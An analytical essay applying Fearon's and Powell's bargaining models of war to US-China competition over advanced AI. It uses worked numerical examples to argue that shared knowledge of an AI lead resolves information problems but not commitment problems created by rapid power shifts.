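# Why clarity about a growing AI lead may not remove the commitment problem

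## What stands between rival states and a deal over AI?

In international relations, a *commitment problem* arises when two sides fail to agree because one would later gain by breaking its promise and nothing could stop it. This can happen even when both see terms they would prefer to a conflict. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the idea because the United States and China are both building increasingly capable systems, and a state that is ahead in AI may be able to use its lead to pull further ahead. A promise that looks reasonable when signed then has to hold after one state has become much stronger.

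The *leader* is the state that is ahead in AI and that both sides expect to pull further ahead. The *trailing state* is behind and expects its relative position to worsen. Writers usually treat the United States as the leader and China as the trailing state. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, does so for simplicity and adds that similar reasoning could apply if the roles were reversed or if Russia took China's place. Delaney also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which fits the United States less well because private companies there make many of the key choices about AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, justify their focus on the US government by arguing that it could buy the most important capabilities from companies, and that foreign governments may assume the government and companies have close ties even where few exist.

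### What the two sides could trade

In most proposals, the leader promises to share the benefits, limit how it uses its systems, or guarantee the trailing state's survival as an independent country. In return, the trailing state stops racing or accepts limits on its own development.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a deal that the United States and China could make before anyone knows who will win the AI race. Each would promise that, if it were the first to build superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain), it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Both have a reason to sign in advance, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20 per cent chance of having everything. But once one side has built superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive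 to share.

Guarantees also differ in how much the leader would have to give up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes a sovereignty guarantee from a balance-of-power guarantee. Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state promises that its AI development will not threaten other states' independence, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A leader could give this guarantee and still pull ahead, since it allows the overall balance of power to shift. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep AI from changing that balance significantly.

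Other proposals restrict development itself. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress toward superintelligence, and each would try to verify for itself that the other complies. In a more lopsided scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments avoid war by agreeing that the United States will develop AI slowly and that China may verify this. China might also receive the previous generation of models, or direct economic benefits from American growth.

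Actual diplomacy has gone much less far. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two sides had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither measure limits what either state may build.

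### Why some deal should beat a conflict

The standard account of why states fail to agree comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why wars recur even though they are destructive. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the stakes a war would produce, because they would keep what the fighting would have destroyed. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides could not find terms that both preferred, not just that a state had something to gain from fighting.

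Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 100, that the leader would win a conflict over it with a probability of 60 per cent, and that the conflict would cost each side 10. The leader can then expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the trailing state 40 − 10 = 30. These are their *outside options*, meaning what each can expect if it refuses a deal. Both states prefer a deal to a conflict if the leader gets more than 50 and the trailing state more than 30, so the leader's share can lie anywhere between 50 and 70. This set of deals is the *bargaining range*. More generally, if the leader wins with probability *p*, and conflict costs the leader *c*<sub>L</sub> and the trailing state *c*<sub>T</sub>, both as fractions of the prize, the leader's share can lie between *p* − *c*<sub>L</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>T</sub>.

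The position of the range depends on the states' relative strength, and its width depends on their combined losses from conflict. If the leader's chance of winning were 80 per cent, the range would run from 70 to 90 and would still be 20 points wide. A lopsided balance therefore makes a deal worse for the weaker side but does not rule one out.

The range of possible deals could be much narrower for AI, because Fearon measures the damage from war relative to the value of what a state could win. If control over advanced AI were worth ten times as much to both states as the prize in the example, and a war did the same damage, the damage to each side would count as 1 point instead of 10 on the scale of 100. The range would shrink to the two points between 59 and 61. A deal would still be possible, but the states could miss it by slightly misjudging where the range lay.

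The result also depends on the two states' attitudes to risk. It holds if neither likes all-or-nothing gambles, which Fearon finds plausible for governments that normally wish to keep their territory and power. If the states dislike such gambles, the range of deals both would accept is wider, and each prefers a guaranteed 20 per cent of the future to a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

### Two obstacles

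If acceptable terms exist, why would rational states miss them? Fearon finds two convincing reasons.

An *information problem* is a failure to agree that arises because a side has private knowledge of its strength or resolve and a reason to misstate it. Suppose the trailing state in the example believes, from what it alone knows, that it has a 65 per cent chance of winning. It expects 55 from a fight and the leader still expects 50, so no division of 100 satisfies both. Both sides would gain from sharing what they know, so ignorance alone does not explain why the disagreement lasts. Each side also wants good terms, which gives a weak state a reason to claim to be strong, while a strong one may need to hide how it would win.

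Fearon illustrates this with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not simply announce this. The Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

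A commitment problem can arise even when neither state has secrets. In Fearon's model, both states know the balance of power and each other's motives, and both would like to avoid the costs of war. The problem comes from a *power shift*, a change over time in what each side could secure for itself by force or other unilateral action. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders watched Russia's military power grow. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. But once it was stronger, Russia would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that fear of Russia's growing power made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself. On this account, the declining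 side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

Sometimes states bargain over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more. A trailing state that agrees to stop developing AI is in a similar position. Unless the leader also slows down, the trailing state's compliance increases the leader's advantage in the next round of bargaining.

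Fearon also considers whether some stakes are indivisible, so that no compromise lies within the range. He calls this logically tenable but less compelling. Most disputes between states have many dimensions, and the parties can add payments or concessions on other matters, take turns, or draw lots. When they do not, the cause is usually domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian War, two candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have alternated as king, but no country would have accepted it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, since even when stakes are indivisible there are agreements that both sides prefer to fighting. Indivisibility is also a weak explanation for failure to reach a deal over superintelligence. Although the prize may seem indivisible, states could divide the economic gains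 and bargain over the pace of development and permitted uses.

### The argument in steps

Fearon argues that states can agree completely about their relative power and still fight, and that a coming shift of power is one reason they might. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, by contrast, held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If such disagreement were the only cause of war, a good measurement of the AI gap would largely prevent a conflict over it.

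1. Both states know how large the gap is, and each knows that the other knows. They can therefore find terms that present strength supports, say 60 for the leader and 40 for the trailing state.
2. The gap keeps growing after they sign.
3. The leader will later want better terms. If its chance of winning a conflict rises from 60 to 80 per cent, it can expect 70 from fighting, and a deal that gives it 60 no longer satisfies it.
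4. Nothing will then enforce the old terms. No authority stands above the two states, and the trailing state has lost much of its own ability to punish a breach.
5. The trailing state foresees this when it considers the offer. It may refuse now, while its outside option is still worth something.

The second step is a forecast about technology. Patell and Guest think that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one, but they consider it far from clear that any state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose the outcomes it prefers and others cannot resist. The third step requires only that the leading state would rather have 70 than 60 and does not expect to lose more than the difference by breaking its word, so it can hold even if that state is not malicious. Delaney points out that even a dominant United States might find that disempowering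 China would do it more harm than good. Delaney is more pessimistic about the fourth step, and finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterwards, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer apply.

The last step is qualified with "may" because a state can tolerate some decline if resisting it would bring heavy losses. In Powell's analysis, bargaining breaks down when shifts of power are large and rapid.

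Patell and Guest distinguish two obstacles for a leader that wants to reassure its rival. If it would be enough to convince the trailing state that the leader has no wish to threaten its survival, the problem is purely informational. If the leader would have an incentive to break its word later, better evidence of its present intentions will not be enough, and it has to change its own future options or incentives. They find that a promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when it is certain that the United States alone will obtain powerful new capabilities. Doubt about whether that will happen makes the task easier, because a modest reassurance may then be enough to keep a rival from drastic steps. Knowing the size of today's gap is different from being certain about tomorrow's, but to the extent that it leads to such certainty, it could make the leader's promises harder to believe.

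A state that refuses a deal over AI need not go to war. In Fearon's model the declining state either fights or gives in, but a state that is behind in AI could also keep racing, hold out for stronger guarantees, or take milder *preventive action* (harm done now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later), such as cyberattacks on the leader's training runs. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Clarity about the AI lead can still help. Two states that misjudge the gap can also face a commitment problem, and shared knowledge would correct the misjudgment but may not be enough for a deal.

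Advice on the talks between Washington and Beijing shows why the distinction matters in practice. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, does not expect Beijing to bargain in good faith over AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls to change China's calculations. China Books Review's *Before parity* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of nuclear weapons, that a credible conversation about control will have to wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities. In terms of the five steps, pressure favours a deal by lowering what the trailing state can get by refusing, but it also widens the gap, which makes the leader's promises harder to believe. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the gap grows and on whether anything could still hold the leader to its word.

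## What would shared knowledge of the gap fix?

Shared knowledge of the gap would remove a cause of conflict. A state that does not know its rival's strength has to guess how much to offer, and faces what Powell calls a *risk-return trade-off*. The rival is more likely to accept a larger offer, but the state keeps less if the rival accepts. The best offer usually carries some risk of refusal, so a state can bargain sensibly and still end up in a conflict that leaves both sides worse off.

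### A strong rival or a weak one

The prize is again 100, and conflict again reduces each side's payoff by 10. The leader makes one final offer, and the trailing state either accepts it or fights. The leader does not know whether its rival is weak or strong. A weak trailing state has a 40 per cent chance of winning and, as before, can expect 30 from a conflict. A strong one, which perhaps has better systems than it has shown in public, has a 55 per cent chance and can expect 45. In this example, either type accepts an offer equal to what it expects from fighting.

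Only two offers are worth considering. If the leader gives up 45, both types accept and it keeps 55. If it gives up 30, a weak rival accepts and the leader keeps 70, but a strong rival fights and the leader's expected share falls to 45 − 10 = 35. If *s* is the probability that the rival is strong, the lower offer is worth 70(1 − *s*) + 35*s* = 70 − 35*s* to the leader, which is more than 55 when *s* is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If *s* is 20 per cent, the lower offer is worth 63, so a leader that wants the largest expected share will make it and accept a 20 per cent risk of conflict.

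If the leader learns the rival's type before making its offer, it gives 30 to a weak rival and 45 to a strong one. Both accept, and the risk of conflict falls to zero. The leader's expected share rises from 63 to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55 = 67. The extra 4 points are the 20 that a conflict would have destroyed, multiplied by the one-in-five chance of conflict. Powell shows that this holds however much the leader has to concede. An offer equal to the rival's outside option gives the rival only what it would get by fighting, so the side making the offer keeps everything that peace saves.

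A weak trailing state may not want the leader to know its type, though. If the leader thought both types equally likely, it would play safe and offer 45, which is 15 points more than a weak rival's outside option. The weak rival would lose those points if the leader learned the truth, so the leader has little reason to believe what it says about its strength. In Fearon's model, announcing a willingness to fight generally does not reduce the risk of war if the announcement carries no risk or expense, because every type would say whatever brought it the best terms. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the warning had little effect because German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Steps that do carry risk or expense, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they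 can bring on the war they are meant to prevent. A reliable measure of the gap would let states learn about each other's strength without taking that risk.

### Would faster progress make things clearer?

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether moving faster would bring such clarity. RAND, a US research organisation, published the collection with Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the contributors take *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of important tasks.

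Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and may prefer to strike early rather than face a stronger adversary later. Between 1945 and 1962, deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises, including over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Kreps concludes that a quicker transition would be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress.

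Kreps assumes only moderate transparency, in which governments can see test results and the scale of training but not every detail of a system. AGI could then also help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. Rival governments could run their own simulations under shared protocols and compare the forecasts. Kreps accepts that a state that opens up while its rival hides could be at a disadvantage, so she proposes adding transparency in small, verifiable steps, using compute tracking, hardware audits and energy-use data.

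The argument relies mostly on transparency. In the worked example, the risk disappears because the leader learns its rival's type, regardless of how fast either state is developing AI. The nuclear comparison doesn't show that better information was the main reason relations steadied after 1962, because the Soviet Union's forces also came closer to matching those of the United States, and that may have helped as much. Kreps also treats the fear of facing a stronger adversary later as a product of ambiguity, but that fear can be accurate.

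Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous. He reports that external testing of new frontier models usually lasts a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. States' strategic positions could change within weeks or months, while the relative stability of the Cold War took years of diplomacy and military dialogue to build. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information.

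The two also disagree about timing. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, there will be no long ambiguous period to shorten, and the harder problem will be getting governments to learn enough in time.

The volume's editors suggest that the answer depends partly on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would probably promote secrecy and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

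Transparency may still be valuable without speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Under some conditions, the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. This is harder if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, besides correcting mistakes about strength, clarity can help enforce a promise, provided the trailing state can still respond to what it sees.

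### Four kinds of clarity

Clarity about an AI lead can mean knowing how large the gap is now, how it will change, what it allows the leader to do militarily, or what the leader intends. A state can know one of these without knowing the others, and each kind of knowledge prevents different failures.

Knowledge of the present gap removes disagreements about who would win today. It would correct a trailing state's mistaken belief that it has a 65 per cent chance of victory. This knowledge is hard to get even with good data on computing power. Brundage notes that one country may operate a data centre in another, that others cannot easily verify how a state uses its chips, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

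Even if both sides know the gap, they may not know how much the other is willing to suffer. Fearon notes that misjudging a rival's costs can lead to war even between states that agree about relative power. Suppose two states are dividing 100 points and both know that the trailing state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a conflict, but the leader does not know whether fighting would cost that state 10 points or 2. The trailing state would accept 30 points if its cost were 10, but would hold out for 38 if its cost were 2. As long as the leader thinks the lower cost is less than 40 per cent likely, its best offer is still 30, with some risk of conflict.

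The effect of measuring the gap also depends on how large it turns out to be. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk of disaster, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, but that it can also make a race more dangerous. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap falls within certain limits. An accurate measurement could therefore show whether a pact is possible.

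If states knew how the gap would change, they would not panic over a shift that is not coming. A trailing state might accept a rise in the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 65 per cent, but take drastic action if it feared that the chance would soon reach 95. Yet uncertainty about the future can also calm states. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect considerable uncertainty about the size and duration of any temporary lead, which gives states less reason for dramatic action. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result by modelling two states that choose between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. In the model, confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither side is sure that it can win. The paper is a preprint,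 and its model is not evidence of how governments behave, but the result gives some reason to doubt that better forecasts would always make a deal easier.

Mistaken beliefs could probably do the most harm when they concern the military value of a lead. Karl Mueller distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders believe, and argues that the beliefs matter more for deterrence. A government that feared its rival was close to being able to carry out a disarming first strike might attack, even if AI could not make such a strike possible. Fearon argues in his own chapter of the volume that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence, but this would reassure only leaders who accepted it. Mueller advises a state in the lead not to exaggerate the military potential of AGI. He adds that the US government has relatively little influence on these beliefs compared with companies, which have strong reason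 to talk up that potential to attract investment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise describes expectations of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as the driver of an all-out race.

Sharing data may not correct these beliefs. Fearon notes that analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions when a question is complex enough. How a large AI lead would affect a nuclear-armed rival is such a question, since no state has yet tried to use such a lead against one.

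Knowing the leader's intentions would help if the trailing state feared a leader that meant it no harm. But such intentions are hard to convey, because, as Mueller warns, reputations change slowly and foreign observers can nearly always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions. The leader can also misread the trailing state. China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy what they can and try to make better use of it, and an American government that knew this would have less reason to fear sabotage. Knowing a rival's intentions is not always reassuring, though. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as Hitler's aims became clearer.

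### Knowing that the other side knows

Suppose the leader discovers through espionage that the trailing state is weak, and offers it 30. The trailing state doesn't know that the leader has found out, so it refuses and demands 45, hoping to pass for a strong state. The leader takes this for a bluff and refuses to raise its offer. Both know the true balance of power, but they could still end up in a conflict because the trailing state is wrong about what the leader knows. If it had known that the leader knew it was weak, it would have had no reason to bluff.

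The case for clarity therefore requires *common knowledge*, not just two well-informed intelligence services. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Fearon cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree". If two sides start from the same assumptions, and both their rationality and their estimates of who would win are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same. Real governments will fall short of this, but measurements both can inspect should bring them closer than secrets neither can reveal.

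Even with common knowledge on all four points, the trailing state would not know what the leader will want later. The leader can disclose that it sincerely intends to honour a 60–40 deal, which is in its interest for now, but it cannot yet show how it will act once it is strong enough to do better by fighting. At that point, the government that made the promise might keep it anyway or change its mind, or a successor that never made the promise might be in office. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's obstacles to superintelligence and gives the commitment problem more weight.

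## Why can a deal fail when both sides know everything?

Opponents can know each other well and still go on fighting. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and Fearon argues that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell gives this as one reason to look beyond private information when explaining war. Studying bargaining under *complete information*, where strength, costs and aims are all common knowledge, does this because private information cannot be the cause if talks still break down.

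### Dividing benefits that arrive over time

In the earlier examples, two states divided a single prize once. In Powell's model, they divide a flow of benefits, such as income or influence, that arrives each period. They can divide current benefits, but neither can commit to a division of future ones. Either state can also use force to lock in an expected share of all future benefits. Force destroys part of the flow, so both would do better without it. The amount each state could lock in changes over time.

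As an illustration, suppose each period brings benefits worth 1. The *discount factor*, meaning the value today of a benefit of 1 that arrives one period later, is 0.9, so the whole flow is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A conflict would destroy 10 per cent of this, and the winner would take the remaining 9. The leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 from fighting now, and the trailing state can expect 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. By not fighting, the two states would save the other 1, which Powell calls the *bargaining surplus*. If promises were binding, both states could accept any division that gave the trailing state between 3.6 and 4.6.

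Now suppose both states know that the leader's chance of winning will jump to 90 per cent next period and stay there. The leader will then expect 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 from fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 for the trailing state, which is worth 1.71 today because it comes a period later. The leader can also hand over all of the current period's benefits, worth 1, so the most it can credibly offer is 2.71. The trailing state can expect 3.6 from fighting now, so it rejects any such deal.

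The leader also loses from this. It would rather give up 3.6 and keep 6.4 than fight for 5.4. But it would have to hand over most of the 3.6 in later periods, when it could do better by refusing.

To put this more generally, let *B* be the total value of the flow and δ the discount factor. Let *L*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>0</sub> be what the leader and the trailing state can secure by force now, and *L*<sub>1</sub> what the leader will be able to secure next period. The most the leader can credibly leave its rival is 1 + δ(*B* − *L*<sub>1</sub>), and bargaining fails if *T*<sub>0</sub> is larger. Since *B* = 1 + δ*B*, Powell can rearrange this as:

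δ*L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub> > *B* − (*L*<sub>0</sub> + *T*<sub>0</sub>)

The left side measures how far power shifts toward the leader in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. In the example the shift is 7.29 − 5.4 = 1.89 and the surplus is 1, so no deal can hold. Equivalently, the two states' claims add up to more than the 10 there is to divide. The trailing state can insist on 3.6 today, and the leader's future claim to 8.1 is worth 7.29 today, for a total of 10.89.

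The leader could solve the problem by handing over another 0.89 at the start, but it has only the current period's benefits to give. Powell calls this a kind of "liquidity constraint" and notes that access to capital markets or outside aid would ease it. A leader that expects to become very rich from AI might be able to borrow a lot against that future wealth, though its lenders would have to trust it to repay.

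The example also assumes that whoever wins a conflict keeps all the surviving benefits for good, which is why fighting is worth as much as 3.6 to the weaker side. A cyberattack that delayed the leader's training runs by a few months would be worth much less, because most of the shift in power would still be to come. The model also assumes that neither state can control the shift. However, *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) points out that a rising state might limit its own future power. Its rival might also deter a build-up that it could fully observe, an argument summarised in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance).

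### Coups, party politics and the limits of punishment

The same logic applies to struggles within countries. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell finds this logic in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups. A poor majority governs, and a rich elite can mount a coup without losing much only when the economy is doing badly. The majority would like to avert the coup by promising low taxes for years. But once the economy recovers, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority will raise taxes again. The elite foresees this, so it mounts the coup during the downturn.

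A long relationship can solve the problem if the balance of power stays the same and both sides are patient enough, because a side that broke its word today could suffer for it later. If the leader's chance of winning stayed at 60 per cent, the left side of the condition would be 4.86 − 5.4 = −0.54, so the condition for failure could not hold. Similarly, in the model by Fudenberg and Koh described earlier, firms could hold each other to a safe pace because each could respond if the other sped up. A power shift weakens this enforcement because it reduces what the victim of a breach can do in return.

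Party politics offers a clear example of this mechanism and the best statistical evidence for it. Rui de Figueiredo modelled two parties that each decide, when in office, whether to leave the other's policies alone. A party that rarely wins elections cannot threaten much retaliation, so when it does win, it tries to make its policies hard to reverse, even if it has to give something up to do so. As the model predicts, fiscal conservatives with a weak hold on a US state legislature were significantly more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governror strike out individual spending items. Powell thinks this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak. A few seats can change control of a legislature overnight because the rules give the majority special powers. No such rule exists between countries, and it is less clear what would make power shift between them so quickly.

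### Who is gaining matters more than who is ahead

A large lead that stays the same size does not prevent a deal. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of winning now and in every later period, the trailing state could expect 0.9 from fighting and the leader 8.1. Both would prefer any division that gave the trailing state between 0.9 and 1.9 to fighting, and the leader would have no reason to change it later.

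The state that is ahead can also be the one that refuses a deal. Suppose the stronger state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today and both sides expect this to fall to 30 per cent next period. It can secure 5.4 by fighting now. Its rival will be able to secure 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 by fighting next period, so the most the rival can credibly leave it is 1 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 4.33. Because this is less than 5.4, the stronger state has reason to attack. This is closer to the usual case of preventive war, in which a strong but declining power strikes a weaker rising one.

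In AI, the leader is both stronger and rising, but its starting position makes only a modest difference. If the rising side went from 30 to 60 per cent instead of from 60 to 90, the left side of Powell's condition would be 2.16 rather than 1.89, and both values are well above the surplus of 1. The starting position matters more when little room remains for a further shift, so a lead that is already overwhelming poses a different problem.

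### How fast is too fast?

Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 60 to 90 per cent in three equal steps. The leader could now leave the trailing state all the benefits of the first three periods, worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81 today, and then a total of 1.9 from the fourth period on, worth about 1.39 today. The total is about 4.10 today, more than the 3.6 that the trailing state can secure by fighting. The leader can keep to this schedule because at each step it prefers waiting for the 8.1 it will get from the fourth period on to fighting at that point. With only two steps, the trailing state's total would be 3.44, which is not quite enough.

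A slower shift gives the leader more time to compensate the trailing state while that state can still enforce the bargain, though it leaves the trailing state no stronger in the end. A deal is also easier to reach when conflict is more destructive. If fighting destroyed 30 per cent of the benefits instead of 10, the trailing state could secure only 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 by fighting now. The leader could secure only 6.3 by fighting after the jump, so it could leave its rival up to 4.33, and a deal would exist even if the whole shift came in a single period. With the other numbers unchanged, a deal exists when fighting destroys more than about 17 per cent of the benefits.

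| How the leader's chance rises from 60 to 90 per cent | Share that conflict destroys | What the trailing state can secure now | Most the leader can credibly leave it | Does a deal exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One jump | 10 per cent | 3.6 | 2.71 | No |
| Two equal steps | 10 per cent | 3.6 | 3.44 | No |
| Three equal steps | 10 per cent | 3.6 | 4.10 | Yes |
| One jump | 30 per cent | 2.8 | 4.33 | Yes |

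Whether a shift is rapid depends on how patient the states are. In the example, a deal requires the shift to take long enough for about 21 per cent of the total value to arrive first. This takes three periods with a discount factor of 0.9 and 24 with a discount factor of 0.99. The factor can be higher because the periods are shorter or because the states care more about the distant future. At 0.99, the total flow is worth 100 and the trailing state can secure 36, but a rise in three equal steps leaves it at most 21.4. As the discount factor approaches one, the benefits from a few periods become a negligible share of the total, so spreading the shift over those periods no longer helps. A few years of generous terms may therefore matter very little to a government that expects superintelligence to settle its position permanently.

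In that limit, Powell's condition for bargaining to fail over a single jump simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the benefits that conflict destroys. If conflict destroys 10 per cent, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 per cent, the jump has to exceed about 43 points, which is impossible when the leader starts at 60 per cent. No jump is large enough if conflict destroys half the benefits, as a nuclear war might well do. But if AI made the stakes ten times larger, as in the earlier example, the share destroyed would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and a jump of just over one point would be enough.

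Powell's one-period condition is sufficient but not necessary for bargaining to fail. Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war. The three-step rise with a discount factor of 0.99 illustrates this. The first step raises what the leader can secure from 54 to 63, a shift of 8.4 by Powell's measure. That shift and the next two are each smaller than the surplus of 10, but no deal exists because the trailing state looks ahead to all three.

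Krainin also finds that a shift may lead to war only after some delay. Suppose that the jump to 90 per cent in the original example is two periods away instead of one. If the states fight at once, they have 9 left between them. If they share one more period's benefits and fight just before the jump, they get 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. Both can gain by waiting, but they still end up fighting. A first round of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the trailing state has accepted what will follow.

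Some gradual shifts pass peacefully. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which each concession makes the receiving side stronger, as Finland feared in 1939. If every concession changes the balance only slightly, the rising side can demand exactly as much as the other will accept each time, and the two never fight. The danger comes from a concession that changes the balance suddenly, such as giving up a mountain pass. How large the change must be to cause fighting depends partly on who gets the surplus created by avoiding conflict. A declining state that gets most of it can accept a larger loss of power before fighting becomes attractive. By this logic, a trailing state might accept a series of modest limits on its AI development but refuse one that took away its last means of catching up.

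Powell doubts that ordinary economic growth shifts power between states fast enough to explain war in this way, though he admits that it is very hard to choose realistic values for such simple models. States can also offset part of a shock by shifting spending from consumption to arms. Applying the argument to AI therefore requires showing that AI would change the balance of power much faster than growth normally does, and that the trailing state could not make up the difference.

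### When keeping the peace costs more than fighting

A deal can fail under complete information even if the balance of power never shifts. In most bargaining models, fighting is costly but arming is free. Powell includes the cost of arming and finds that if deterrence is expensive enough, at least one state may prefer war. Suppose both states are very patient and a war would destroy 10 per cent of all benefits. If the states together had to spend more than 10 per cent of the benefits in each period to deter each other, at least one would do better by fighting once and, if it won, saving the money from then on.

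US President Dwight Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the United States might have to stay ready indefinitely to inflict greater losses than the Soviet Union could inflict on it. The cost, he wrote, "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower apparently thought deterrence would work but worried about paying for it forever. An AI race with no end in sight could create a similar temptation even if neither side was pulling ahead. Limits on spending would then help both states if each could check the other's compliance.

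A deal can also fail because of politics inside one of the states. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction has to share its country's resources with a domestic opponent. If winning a war would make the faction more secure in office, it may prefer a large share of what is left after the war to a smaller share of what peace would preserve. The opponent would give the faction more to keep the peace, but cannot commit to continuing once it takes power itself. A settlement that suits both countries can therefore fail, and measuring the AI gap more accurately would not prevent this.

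### How proof of a growing lead could end talks

So far, both states have known for certain that the jump was coming. Suppose instead that the jump is only possible, and that both states agree on how likely it is. Powell's general condition in *The Inefficient Use of Power* depends on the shift both sides expect, so it covers this case too.

In the original example, the leader can secure 8.1 next period if the jump comes and 5.4 if it doesn't. If the two are equally likely, the average is 6.75, and the most the leader can credibly offer the trailing state is 1 + 0.9 × 3.25, or about 3.93. A deal is possible because this is more than the 3.6 the trailing state needs to accept. Each additional ten percentage points in the probability of a jump lowers the leader's maximum offer by about 0.24, so the trailing state refuses once it thinks the jump is more than about 63 per cent likely.

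Suppose that, before the two states sign a deal, an inspection reveals whether the jump is coming. If both initially put the chance of a jump at 50 per cent, they would have reached a deal without the inspection. With it, there is an even chance that they learn the jump is coming, in which case the trailing state fights. The inspection raises the risk of conflict from zero to one half, and the two states' combined expected loss is 0.5.

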